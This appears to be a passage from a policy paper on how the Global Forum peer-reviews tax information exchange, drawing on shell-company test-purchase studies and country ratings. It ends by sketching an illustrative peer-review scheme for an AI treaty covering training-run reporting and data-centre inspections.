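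In a French case that shows this reasoning, someone secretly recorded one of the country's richest people and her wealth manager discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. After the treaty was amended, the manager thought it too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it back to France. He suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France.

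Several things could explain why the fall was only 11%. Many evaders may have thought they were still unlikely to be caught. Others may have held their accounts through shell companies in places such as Panama, so the bank data would not record them as French or German. According to the paper, this kind of money might have reacted strongly to the treaties. The data also include deposits of multinational companies, which had no reason to fear an exchange of bank information. And some people may have declared their money but left it where it was.

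The study measures the effect of treaties, not of peer reviews. It ends in mid-2011, little more than a year after the first reviews started and more than two years before the first ratings. It is still relevant to the design of reviews. The study points out that checking whether treaties are properly drafted and enforced is necessary but not sufficient, because even perfect compliance achieves little if the method of exchange is weak. A forum could also rate every jurisdiction it reviewed Compliant while evaders kept their money in one it had not reviewed.

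Their findings support a single multilateral agreement that covers all havens at once. By July 2017 the multilateral convention covered all financial centres and had created more than 7,000 exchange relationships, according to the OECD. The forum also insists on agreements with every relevant partner and reviews non-members, which makes it harder to find a haven like Westholm. The 11% estimate therefore comes from a period when moving the money was easier than it would be today.

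Automatic exchange, which began in 2017, further complicates studies of more recent deposits. A Norlander who closes a Sandholm account after that date may be reacting to his bank's annual report on the account rather than to the chance that a tax inspector will request information about it. A study cannot attribute a fall in deposits after 2017 to exchange on request, let alone to the reviews, unless it controls for automatic exchange.

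### Tax recovered

Johannesen and Zucman also looked at how much income European owners of Swiss accounts voluntarily declared. They found no sign that the treaties had made these people more honest, although they could not rule out an effect in other havens. The French heiress's money eventually returned to France, but only after newspapers had published her conversations.

A tax authority can count the tax it collects after a request, but deciding what caused the collection is harder. Suppose Norland recovers EUR 200,000 from the builder. Sandholm's automatic report first revealed the account, the request produced the bank statements, and the bank had kept them properly because a review had criticised its supervisors. If automatic exchange, exchange on request and peer review were each credited with the full amount, it would be counted three times.

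The builder might also confess before Norland writes to anyone, because he has read that banks will soon report foreigners' accounts. The tax he then paid would come from a voluntary disclosure prompted by automatic exchange, and adding it to the proceeds of requests would make exchange on request look more productive than it was. Even a figure for requests alone would include cases in which a cooperative partner would have answered without being reviewed.

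### Isolating the effect of a rating

The EU's rule offers one possible test of whether poor ratings lead to reform. Jurisdictions just above and just below the line between Largely Compliant and Partially Compliant have similar systems, but only those below it face a possible listing. If Westholm, just below the line, reformed much faster than Sandholm, just above it, the likely reason would be the lower rating and the threat attached to it. The test could not separate the effect of the rating from that of the threat, and only about a dozen jurisdictions are in the two lowest grades, so there are very few cases to study.

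Researchers could also use the review schedule as a test, comparing how response times changed in jurisdictions after their reviews with how they changed over the same period in jurisdictions not yet reviewed. They would need several years of response times from many competent authorities, and these figures are confidential by default. They would also have to account for the order of the reviews. The forum delayed its reviews of how jurisdictions exchanged information in practice for those with the weakest laws, so the jurisdictions reviewed early were probably already better at answering requests.

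## Whether the ratings measure real transparency and treat states equally

Any study of the ratings' effects has to assume that a better rating means better conduct. Some critics dispute this because they think a government can satisfy the reviewers while people go on hiding money behind companies registered there. Others think the forum is gentler with powerful states than with small ones.

Each complaint could be about peer review or about the standard the peers apply. One way to tell is to imagine strict outside inspectors applying the same ten requirements to Sandholm. If they would give it the same grade as the forum did, any fault is in the requirements. If they would grade it lower, the fault is in how the forum gathers evidence or in leaving the judgement to other governments.

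### Mock compliance

Suppose the G20 wants Sandholm to open its company records and Sandholm's law firms want them kept closed. The government can placate both by passing the law that the reviewers recommend and giving the registrar only two inspectors to enforce it. Political scientists call it mock compliance when a state formally adopts an international rule but doesn't follow it in practice.

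The political economist Richard Woodward has applied the idea to tax transparency. The argument is that a government complies only on paper when domestic interest groups are too strong to defy and outside pressure is too strong to ignore. Many jurisdictions arguably responded to the OECD's first transparency proposals this way. The temptation is greatest when an agreement has losers, such as Sandholm. If Sandholm reveals who owns Larkfield, Norland collects the tax and Sandholm's law firms lose a client.

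The forum replies that it reviews practice as well as law, and its reviews do catch simpler forms of mock compliance. It refused to upgrade the British Virgin Islands in 2025 because nobody was enforcing the new legislation. A more careful pretence is harder to detect. Sandholm might report excellent inspection figures because its inspectors visited every law firm and found a completed ownership form in every file, even though nobody checked whether the names on the forms were true.

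Officials at the FATF, which runs similar reviews of rules against money laundering, have admitted this problem. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) quotes the FATF president's complaint in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers took a "basic tick-box approach".

### Trying to buy an anonymous company

Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, posed as clients to test whether firms that set up companies really identify their clients. Sharman (2014) explains in *Global Shell Games* that they invented 21 consultants and sent thousands of emails to these firms. Each consultant wanted a company and asked what identity documents the firm needed.

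The emails gave ordinary reasons for wanting a company, such as lower taxes, limited liability and confidentiality. The researchers randomly varied the client's profile, so some consultants came from countries with little corruption and others looked like possible corrupt officials or terrorist financiers. They hid the origin of the emails and waited at least three months before approaching the same firm again. The firms did not know they were being tested, whereas Sandholm's registrar knows exactly when the forum's assessors will arrive.

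The first round, in 2010 and 2011, covered almost 3,800 firms in more than 170 jurisdictions.

| Result | Emails | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 4,365 | 61% |
| Refusal to do business | 747 | 10% |
| Firm asked for photo identification | 1,418 | 20% |
| Firm asked for no photo identification | 616 | 9% |

Twenty-two percent of the replies offered a company without asking for photo identification. Firms mostly paid little attention to how suspicious the client seemed, though they were warier of possible terrorist financing.

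The results by type of country contradicted the usual view of tax havens. The table below combines two measures. The first, from Findley and colleagues, is the average number of firms a client would have to approach before one offered a company without requiring identification. The second is from *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), which analysed emails from supposed clients in eight rich countries with little corruption.

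| Location of the firm | Approaches needed | Replies that fell short of requiring certified photo identification or refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Tax havens and offshore centres | More than 25 | 35.5% |
| Developing countries | 12 | 55.6% |
| OECD countries | About 10 | 51.2% |

Firms in tax havens did best on both measures. Firms in OECD countries did worse than those in developing countries on the first measure but slightly better on the second.

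American firms ignored 78% of the emails, perhaps because many serve only domestic clients. But 274 of the 660 replies from the United States, more than 40%, offered a company without requiring identification.

A firm that offers a company by email might still ask for a passport before completing the sale. Allred and colleagues think this is unlikely. In an earlier study, Sharman went through to the last step with 45 firms and formed companies in Nevada, Britain and the Seychelles. None of the firms changed its requirements along the way.

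The researchers had expected the havens to do well, since they depend on selling companies and had much to lose from a blacklisting. Firms there reacted when an email mentioned the international rules, while firms elsewhere mostly did not. This counts against the idea that havens only pretend to comply. Outside pressure seems to have changed how private firms in the havens behaved, as well as the laws their parliaments passed.

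### What the experiment implies for official ratings

Allred and colleagues compared the conduct of the firms in their experiment with the grades the FATF had given the firms' countries on three relevant rules. Two of the grades did not predict conduct, and the third explained less than 4% of the variation, so the grades would have been almost no help to a client looking for an anonymous company.

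These were not the forum's ratings, which did not yet exist in 2011, and the FATF grades of that period depended largely on a country's laws. The forum did not expressly require information on beneficial owners until 2016. The experiment therefore does not prove the forum's ratings wrong, but it is a good reason not to assume that officials can judge private conduct from documents and interviews.

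Laws did make some difference. Findley and colleagues compared the firms' answers with a separate index of each jurisdiction's rules on financial secrecy and money laundering. Differences in the rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation in the answers.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with more than 5,400 emails. Between the two experiments, the forum made beneficial ownership part of its standard and many governments tightened their laws.

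| Share of all emails | 2010 to 2011 | 2020 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm asked for certified photo identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Firm asked for uncertified photo identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Firm asked for no photo identification | 8.7% | 10% |
| Firm refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |

The researchers call their comparison tentative because the two rounds used different pools of firms. The small rise in offers without identification may not reflect a real change, but they found no sign of the improvement that a decade of new rules should have produced.

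The experiment also tests only one of the places where Norland might find the builder's name. Even if the law firm never asked who he was, Larkfield's bank might have. The results would not reflect the new public registers of owners either, because the emails tested only whether firms asked for documents. But Findley and colleagues mention that Britain's register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, and a register is of limited use if nobody checks the entries.

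The forum's standard requires jurisdictions to supervise the firms that keep ownership records, so strict inspectors who bought companies under false names could lower Sandholm's grade under the existing requirements. The weakness is in how the forum collects evidence, not in peer review itself. Governments could agree to let a contractor make test purchases before each review, and officials from other jurisdictions could still judge the results.

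Test purchases would not help Norland if it had no idea that the builder owned anything abroad. Tax Justice Network's *Tax Justice Briefing* (2012) objected that the OECD standard assumed there were only "a few bad apples", which exchange on request would be enough to deal with. Better reviewing could not answer this objection, because it concerns the standard itself. Governments have partly answered it by adding automatic exchange.

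### Comparison with the Financial Secrecy Index

The Tax Justice Network also publishes the best-known alternative to the forum's ratings, the Financial Secrecy Index. It released the latest edition on 3 June 2025, according to Corruption Watch's *Financial secrecy a growing driver of autocracy* (2025). The Tax Justice Network's *Indexes & tools* lists the top ten as the United States, Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Guernsey and Japan. The United States has a satisfactory rating from the forum, although the index ranks it as the worst offender.

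Much of this disagreement arises because the index combines a secrecy score, from 0 to 100, with a jurisdiction's share of the world's offshore financial services. The United Kingdom ranked 20th with a score of 45, just behind the Cayman Islands with 73, according to BVI News' *BVI ranked in top 20 countries enabling financial secrecy* (2025). British law leaves much less room for secrecy, but Britain serves so many foreign clients that its smaller gaps matter more to the world.

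The forum rates a jurisdiction's compliance without adjusting for its share of the market. If Sandholm and Germany had the same gaps with the same effect on exchange, they should get the same rating, although Germany would rank far higher on the index. The rating is more useful for judging whether Sandholm will answer Norland's letter, and the index for deciding which country's reforms would do most to reduce secrecy worldwide.

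The secrecy score on its own is closer to a rating, but the two bodies disagree about what transparency requires. The index gives credit for ownership information only if companies must register it with a government authority. The forum also accepts information held by the company or another private record keeper, as long as officials can obtain it. Tax Justice Network's *OECD stretches the truth to give the US a better transparency rating* (2018) praises the forum's reports as a source of facts for the index but objects to the ratings the forum draws from them.

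This part of the dispute is therefore mainly about the standard. A government register has advantages, since Norland's request would not depend on a law firm that might close or tip off its client. But a legal duty to register is a poor measure of what the register contains. In Ghana, which had such a duty, the forum's reviewers found that 30% of companies had not filed their annual returns, which a rating based only on the law would have missed.

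### The United States and Ghana in 2018

The United States is the most important test of whether power affects the ratings. Like every other jurisdiction, it cannot veto its own report, but assessors and committee members might still hesitate to give it a low rating.

In the first round, the Global Forum rated the United States Largely Compliant overall and on ownership information, although the reviewers had noticed a serious gap. If a limited liability company had one owner and no tax connection with the United States, there might be no information in the country about who owned it.

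The second review of the United States lowered its ownership rating to Partially Compliant but left its overall rating unchanged. OECD's *United States 2018 Second Round* (2018) reports that the country had received more than 2,600 requests in three years and that its partners considered it very important and reliable. But since July 2010 it had not ratified any signed exchange agreement that needed ratification, so it had no exchange relationship in force with 38 of its 129 partners.

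Tax Justice Network compared this result with Ghana's and saw bias.

| | United States | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant elements | 5 | 8 |
| Largely Compliant elements | 4 | 0 |
| Partially Compliant elements | 1 (ownership) | 1 (ownership) |
| Non-Compliant elements | 0 | 1 (quality and speed) |
| Overall rating | Largely Compliant | Partially Compliant |

Ghana had more Compliant elements but a worse overall rating because it answered requests so slowly. It received eight requests during the review period and processed five. Four of those five answers took more than a year, even though the tax authority or another public body already had the information. Four requests reached the tax authority between March and September 2016, but the unit that handled them did not receive them until January 2017.

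Outside inspectors might well have given Ghana the same grade, because sound laws do not help a partner whose letter sits in the wrong office for months. But the forum's guidance would also have allowed a Largely Compliant rating, and five requests are not much evidence for judging a country.

The American grade is harder to defend. Only one element was rated Partially Compliant, and it normally takes three to rule out a satisfactory rating. But the forum can depart from the count when a weak element is especially important, and ownership information surely is important in a country where so many shell companies are sold. Partners also praised the United States as reliable, but that didn't help the 38 without an agreement in force.

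In December 2016 the FATF had been much harsher, rating the United States Non-Compliant on the transparency of company ownership. The two bodies apply different tests, so the forum's higher grade does not prove favouritism. The FATF also relies on reviews by other governments, so its rating shows that peers can give the lowest grade to a powerful state, even a founding member.

### The American ownership rule since 2024

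The United States then seemed to fix much of the problem. The Corporate Transparency Act, which took effect in January 2024, required many companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. The FATF raised the country's rating on company ownership to Largely Compliant, partly because of the act, according to JD Supra's *FATF Re-Rates United States*.

On 26 March 2025 the Treasury issued an interim rule that limited the duty to foreign companies registered to do business in the country. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, found that this exempted 99% of the entities that previously had to report, as Lellos and Brocki (2026) describe in *GAO Highlights Critical Gaps in CTA Interim Final Rule*. The Treasury made the change final on 14 August 2026, with limited amendments. GAO's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision*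 (2026) explains that foreign companies that still have to report need not name American owners. If the builder formed Larkfield in Delaware today, the company would not have to report him under the act.

The forum responded in its June 2026 monitoring report on the United States. According to *OECD Scolds US On Beneficial Ownership; Ratings Cut Unlikely* (Burroughes, 2026), the forum criticised the narrower rule and the lack of penalties for companies that fail to report. It also found that the rules on identifying the beneficial owners of trusts were still incomplete, as they had been in 2018. The United States must submit a schedule for completing the work and report on its progress by 31 March 2027.

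The forum did not, however, include the United States among the jurisdictions it found to be backsliding. OECD's *Outcomes and aggregate results* (2026) names only Andorra, Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, all for slower answers. The last American review took place before the Corporate Transparency Act existed, so the forum may have seen the country as back near its starting point rather than below it. If so, a government can pass a major reform between reviews and then undo most of it without the forum treating the reversal as backsliding. That would be a gap in the monitoring rules, and it would protect Sandholm as much as the United States.

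The United States' overall rating is still Largely Compliant. Burroughes quotes a Swiss lawyer, David Wallace Wilson, who doubts that the forum will lower it and asks what will happen if the United States does not comply. Under the forum's rules, monitoring normally leads to a lower rating only if a problem persists after the forum has called for action in an earlier monitoring report, and the June report was the first on the United States. The next monitoring round is due to start in 2028.

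That round should provide better evidence of whether the forum treats states equally. Jamaica and Curaçao received the same demand for a schedule in June 2026. If the forum later downgraded them for doing nothing but spared the United States after similar inaction, the charge of favouritism would be much stronger.

### Other rich countries

Some wealthy members have received low ratings. In the first round, the forum rated Luxembourg and Cyprus Non-Compliant and Austria Partially Compliant, and it held Switzerland back from an ordinary review of its practice. Orbitax's *OECD Publishes Exchange of Information Peer Review Reports* says that in the second round the forum lowered Finland from Compliant to Largely Compliant in the same batch of reports that raised Portugal to Compliant. The forum had already lowered Australia and Canada from Compliant.

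The monitoring results also show little sign of leniency towards rich countries. Five of the 15 OECD members with finished reports are under closer follow-up for slow progress, compared with four of the other 24 jurisdictions. The forum issued new recommendations to France and Ireland after partners complained about them.

These measures were mild, though. Finland, Australia and Canada all moved from one satisfactory grade to another, which has no consequences under the EU's rules, and closer follow-up means more paperwork. The rich jurisdictions that got failing grades in the first round were mostly small or medium-sized states. Their failures are good evidence that OECD or EU membership does not guarantee a pass, but weaker evidence of how the forum would treat a great power.

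The consequences of a rating are unequal. The EU blacklist covers only jurisdictions outside the EU, so a Non-Compliant rating would automatically put Sandholm on the list but could not put Luxembourg there. This difference comes from how the EU decided to use the ratings, not from the reviewers or the ten requirements, so even perfectly impartial reviews could not remove it.

### The complaints of poorer countries

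Most forum members are developing countries, but few of them helped write the standard. The OECD wrote one of the two model texts behind it, and only 11 jurisdictions outside the OECD helped draft the other. A country like Ghana now has an equal voice in the plenary, including over changes to the terms of reference, but countries that join late have to start from a text that others wrote.

The forum's defenders point to its wide membership and the help it gives. In a submission to the United Nations, OECD (2023) described the forum as one of several bodies through which governments cooperate on tax, and said it shared the UN's goal of making such cooperation inclusive and effective.

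Another complaint is that developing countries may have to give up tax revenue to get information. Tax Justice Network argued in its 2012 briefing that these countries could not count on getting simple information exchange agreements and might have to accept full double taxation treaties instead. Such treaties often limit the tax a country can charge on dividends, interest and royalties paid to foreigners. For example, companies in a poor country might pay EUR 100 million a year in dividends to investors in Norland. If a treaty cut the tax on these payments from 15% to 5%, the poor country would lose EUR 10 million a year in return for the right to request tax information from Norland.

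The multilateral convention has removed much of this problem, because its members can exchange information without making such concessions. But as Tax Justice Network pointed out in 2018, the United States has joined only the original version, which is limited to OECD countries. Ghana could therefore use the convention to send requests to every other member but not to the United States, which has the largest share of the offshore market.

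A poor country also has to pay for company registers, inspectors and an office that answers foreign requests, even if it receives only eight in three years, as Ghana did. Reviews continue to find gaps in such countries. In July 2025 the forum called for improvements in Honduras, Madagascar and Mongolia, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Says Three Nations Need Tax Transparency Improvement* (2025). Even if these findings are accurate, a new ownership register may not be the best use of a small tax authority's budget.

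The forum answers that developing countries gain revenue too. OECD's *Global Forum Annual Report 2023* (2023) reports that they have identified over EUR 41 billion. This total does not show how much went to the poorest members or how much resulted from requests for information. The forum's training can help members send better requests, but only if they have investigators with suspicions to follow up.

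These complaints are mostly about the standard and who controls it. Even impartial inspectors would have marked Ghana down for slow answers, and they could not have made the United States ratify an agreement. Developing countries that want different rules have therefore turned to the United Nations, whose General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a framework convention on tax cooperation. The committee's mandate includes exchange of information, and its work is due to finish in 2027. The United States withdrew from the talks in February 2025. A UN convention could give Ghana more say over the rules it has to follow, but it would not give Ghana access to American records unless the United States joined.

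## A peer review of AI treaty obligations on the same pattern

Governments could check each other's promises on AI by keeping the forum's procedure and replacing its ten tax requirements with new ones. Under the main international arrangements for AI so far, states or companies report on themselves. Under the newest proposal, independent experts rather than other governments would examine companies.

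### Review provisions in current AI agreements

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty is binding and is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States outside Europe can join, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

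The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. The Dutch database's table includes Albania's signature from a month later but still gives no date for the convention to take effect for the EU.

The Council of Europe's treaty (2024) requires each party to report on its own conduct within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The report covers what the party has done about AI used by public authorities and by private companies. It goes to a Conference of the Parties, in which every party has a seat. The conference decides on the report's format and can make recommendations, but the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says these recommendations are not legally binding. The conference has no fixed meeting schedule.

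Each party must also have domestic bodies that oversee compliance independently, but the treaty does not provide for officials from one party to examine another. The parties' reports resemble the yearly self-assessments that the forum used until 2024. However, the forum had already reviewed those jurisdictions in detail, while the conference would have little besides each government's own account.

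In a report for the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly, Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir expected the reporting duty and "peer pressure" to bring progress over time. Peers can press a government harder if they know things it has not chosen to tell them.

The parties might be able to add a peer review without amending the treaty, because the conference writes its own rules of procedure and those rules must make the follow-up effective. But the conference must adopt the rules by consensus, so a single government that maintained its objection could block a peer review.

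Reviewers would also struggle to apply one test to every party. Each party chooses whether to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures", and Ukraine has chosen the second. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, so it might not apply to a very powerful model until the company that trained it offered it to users.

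The G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, took a different approach with its Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025 the OECD has hosted a reporting framework in which companies answer the same questions about how they follow the code. The companies describe their own conduct, whereas the Global Forum, which the OECD also hosts, examines states on tax.

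Britain made the newest proposal on 30 November 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
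- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The independent checks would apply to developers. The announcement does not mention any check on whether governments keep their side of the agreement.

There is still time to add a peer review. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The G20 gave the tax reviews their political backing in 2009. However, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" that has to deal with American reservations and Chinese ambitions. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports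 that Britain also wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI legislation. If the agreement came first, reviewers of Britain might at first have no dedicated AI act to read.

### A proposal to certify jurisdictions

The most detailed plan for checking states is older than all three arrangements. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of firms or AI projects. It would examine whether a state had put international minimum standards into its law and could reliably enforce them. National regulators would still deal with the companies, so fewer outsiders would need to see a developer's technical secrets.

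The proposal borrows from three existing bodies.

| Body | What it examines | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization | How well a state oversees its airlines and airports | Other states can bar the state's airlines |
| International Maritime Organization | Whether a state meets shipping standards | Foreign ports can inspect, detain or turn away its ships |
| Financial Action Task Force | Laws against money laundering and how well they work | The state can go on a black or grey list |

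In each case, the international body reports on the state, and governments or markets penalize it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, checks whether a foreign country's oversight meets the aviation standards. If it does not, the agency can bar all that country's airlines from operating in the United States, including a careful airline whose planes are in perfect order. That airline then has a reason to press its government for better oversight.

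For AI, Trager and colleagues suggest restricting both imports and exports. Certified states would refuse products if any AI in the products' supply chain came from an uncertified jurisdiction. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified jurisdictions. A state might have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified.

That last condition is meant to solve a common problem with sanctions, that each government would rather another bore the burden of imposing them. If the restrictions are already law, they apply unless governments agree to lift them. But a country with an important market might leave the agreement, and others might follow. A club of states with weaker obligations would be easier to start and would lose less if one member left.

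The organisation could also monitor companies directly for a state that lacked the staff. This would help small countries, but the organisation would then be certifying a system that was partly its own work. The forum's secretariat has a milder version of this conflict when it advises a government on reforms and later drafts that government's review.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* leaves open who would examine the states. The aviation body conducts its own audits, while the Financial Action Task Force relies on officials from other governments, as the tax forum does. A later plan, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), recommends a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of developers. Officials from several countries would then work on the same problem, but the audits would still examine companies rather than states.

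A peer review could supply the evidence for certification. It would also be more informative than a certificate, because a government's partners could learn from the four grades and the list of recommendations what is wrong as well as whether the government passed.

### An illustrative treaty

The rest of this design is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. Suppose Norland, Sandholm and sixty other states sign a treaty with three duties. Each state must make developers report large training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. It must also inspect large data centres and answer inquiries from the other parties.

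The treaty must define "large". Trager and colleagues suggested licences for models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and for data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips, and noted that the first figure would need adjusting over time. This example uses 10<sup>26</sup> operations and 10,000 chips.

Kestrel, an invented developer in Norland, announces a powerful model but has not reported a training run. Norland's AI regulator finds invoices showing that Kestrel rented 15,000 chips in Sandholm for 200 days. Suppose each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and Kestrel used 40% of that capacity. The total is then:

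15,000 × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 200 × 86,400 ≈ 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. By this estimate, Kestrel should have reported the run. But if Kestrel used only 30% of the capacity, the total falls to about 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and it had nothing to report. Norland can't tell from the invoices whether Kestrel should have reported the run, so it asks Sandholm how much computing Kestrel used, when, and for what.

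The inquiry can fail at the same points as the letter about Larkfield. The data centre may have recorded only the name of a company that resells computing. Sandholm's regulator may have no power to demand the records. Or the regulator's only expert may answer after Kestrel has released the model to millions of users.

### Records, powers and cooperation

The three parts of the tax standard can be applied quite easily to the AI treaty. Somebody in Sandholm must have the information, the regulator must be able to get it, and the regulator must be able and willing to share it. Eight elements are enough for this treaty.

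| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A.1 Training reports | Developers report each large run before it starts and identify who ultimately controls them |
| A.2 Data centre records | Operators record their chips and each customer's use of them, and keep the records for five years |
| A.3 Inspections | The regulator inspects every large data centre at least once a year, sometimes without notice |
| B.1 Powers | The regulator can demand records and enter data centres, including for a foreign inquiry |
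| B.2 Rights | Companies can appeal, but appeals and notices must not unduly delay an answer |
| C.1 Legal basis | The regulator can lawfully answer inquiries from every party |
| C.2 Confidentiality | Regulators protect inquiries and answers, and may withhold technical secrets that the inquiry does not need |
| C.3 Quality and speed | The regulator answers within 30 days or explains the delay, and sends clear inquiries |

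Element A.2 has to cover data centres that are too small for compulsory inspections. Three centres with 9,000 chips each would all be below the limit of 10,000, but together, at 40% of capacity, they could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 107 days. The duty to report must therefore depend on the developer's total computing use, wherever the chips are.

The AI version of the domestic tax interest problem falls under B.1. Kestrel may have broken Norland's law without breaking Sandholm's. If Sandholm's regulator can demand records only when it suspects a breach of its own law, it cannot help Norland, although the treaty obliges it to.

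The exception in C.2 should be narrow. Norland does not need Kestrel's training methods or the trained model to find out whether the run was above the threshold, so Sandholm could reasonably withhold both. But Sandholm should not be able to treat the size of the run as a trade secret, since that would defeat almost every inquiry.

### Questions for Phase 1 and evidence for Phase 2

Reviewers would first read Sandholm's law and then find out what happens under it.

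| Element | Phase 1 question | Phase 2 evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A.1 | Must foreign developers report when they rent computing in Sandholm? | Reports received, compared with data centres' lists of large customers |
| A.2 | Must an operator identify the final user behind a reseller? | A sample of records, compared with chip purchases and electricity use |
| A.3 | Can inspectors arrive without notice? | Date, findings and any penalty for each inspection |
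| B.1 | Can the regulator act if nobody has broken Sandholm's law? | Demands for records and how long companies took to comply |
| B.2 | Can the regulator postpone telling a company about an inquiry? | Number and length of appeals |
| C.1 | Are the treaty and the legislation it needs in force? | Inquiries refused, with reasons |
| C.2 | Who may see a foreign inquiry? | Office procedures, staff interviews and any leaks |
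| C.3 | None | Other parties' accounts of the answers they received |

Some of this evidence is better than what the tax forum usually collects, because reviewers can compare records that different people keep for different reasons. A developer that hides a run from the regulator still has to pay the data centre, which still has to buy electricity, and both transactions leave records.

Reviewers could also borrow a method from the researchers who tried to buy anonymous companies. Before the visit, a contractor could try to rent several thousand chips from Sandholm's data-centre operators in the name of an unknown company, and note which operators asked who was behind the company. The parties would have to authorise this in the treaty. It would test A.2 much better than interviewing an operator who has had months to prepare.

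### The United States in 2026

Recent American practice illustrates how little reviewers might learn from the law alone. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Another developer, OpenAI, initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

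Suppose the illustrative treaty also required governments to check powerful models before release. A Phase 1 team would read the executive order and find no such obligation, so it would probably have to rate the element Not in Place. A Phase 2 team would ask developers what happened when they wanted to release a model, and might find that developers did not feel free to refuse a check.

This is the reverse of mock compliance, since the practice is stricter than the law. Under the forum's exception for such cases, the element could still be rated Partially Compliant. That seems about right, because other parties would benefit from the checks but could not count on them. Officials could drop an informal practice without asking Congress, or apply it to one company but not its competitor.

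Reviewers would also need the government's cooperation. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders cannot easily establish which models officials examined or what standard they applied. If a government withheld the same facts from reviewers, they should follow the forum's approach to Gabon and not assume that the government's checks worked.

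Published law is an even worse guide where security is involved. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence and national security because many of the rules are unpublished, and a researcher cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist. Reviewers could tell the difference if governments agreed to give them confidential access.

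The Global Forum keeps businesses out of its formal evaluations. An AI review should at least interview developers and data centre operators separately from the government, because they may be the only other people who know what officials asked them to do.

### A sample rating

Sandholm's first full review covers 2029 to 2031. Sandholm has six large data centres, so its regulator should have carried out at least 18 inspections in those three years. Other parties sent it 12 inquiries.

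| Element | Determination | Finding in practice | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.1 Training reports | Needs Improvement: foreign developers are exempt | Three large runs went unreported | Partially Compliant |
| A.2 Data centre records | In Place | Records were complete in the sample | Compliant |
| A.3 Inspections | In Place | 7 of 18 took place, all with notice | Partially Compliant |
| B.1 Powers | In Place | Companies complied promptly | Compliant |
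| B.2 Rights | In Place | One short appeal | Compliant |
| C.1 Legal basis | In Place | No refusals | Compliant |
| C.2 Confidentiality | In Place | No known leaks | Compliant |
| C.3 Quality and speed | None | 9 of 12 answers arrived within 30 days | Largely Compliant |

Sandholm has two Partially Compliant elements, one fewer than the tax forum's usual limit, so it could be rated Largely Compliant overall if the rating depended only on the count.

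That would be too generous. Sandholm answers letters well, but it performs poorly on two of the treaty's three duties because it exempts the developers most likely to use its data centres and misses most of its inspections. Reviewers should rate Sandholm Partially Compliant overall and explain that they gave more weight to A.1 and A.3.

It would be safer to settle this before the first review. The parties could agree that no state gets a satisfactory overall rating unless it is at least Largely Compliant on both training reports and inspections. Otherwise, a powerful state in Sandholm's position would have good reason to insist on the count, and reviewers would have to defend their judgement in every such case.

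### Follow-up and its triggers

Sandholm would receive two in-box recommendations. The first, on its law, would be to extend the reporting duty to foreign developers that train models on its territory. The second, on its practice, would be to carry out the inspections it has missed, some of them unannounced. Sandholm could not satisfy both by passing an act, because the second requires it to carry out inspections.

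The tax forum can take years to lower a rating through monitoring. An AI treaty could require a report after 12 months and start an in-depth review if any of these things happened:

- Sandholm had not changed its law by then;
- another party supplied credible evidence of a large run that nobody had reported;
- the number of advanced chips in Sandholm had doubled since the review.

The second trigger would apply to Kestrel. If Sandholm's records confirmed that Kestrel had used 40% of the chips' capacity, Norland would have evidence of an unreported run above the threshold. The committee could then ask how many other unreported runs there were without waiting for the next monitoring round.

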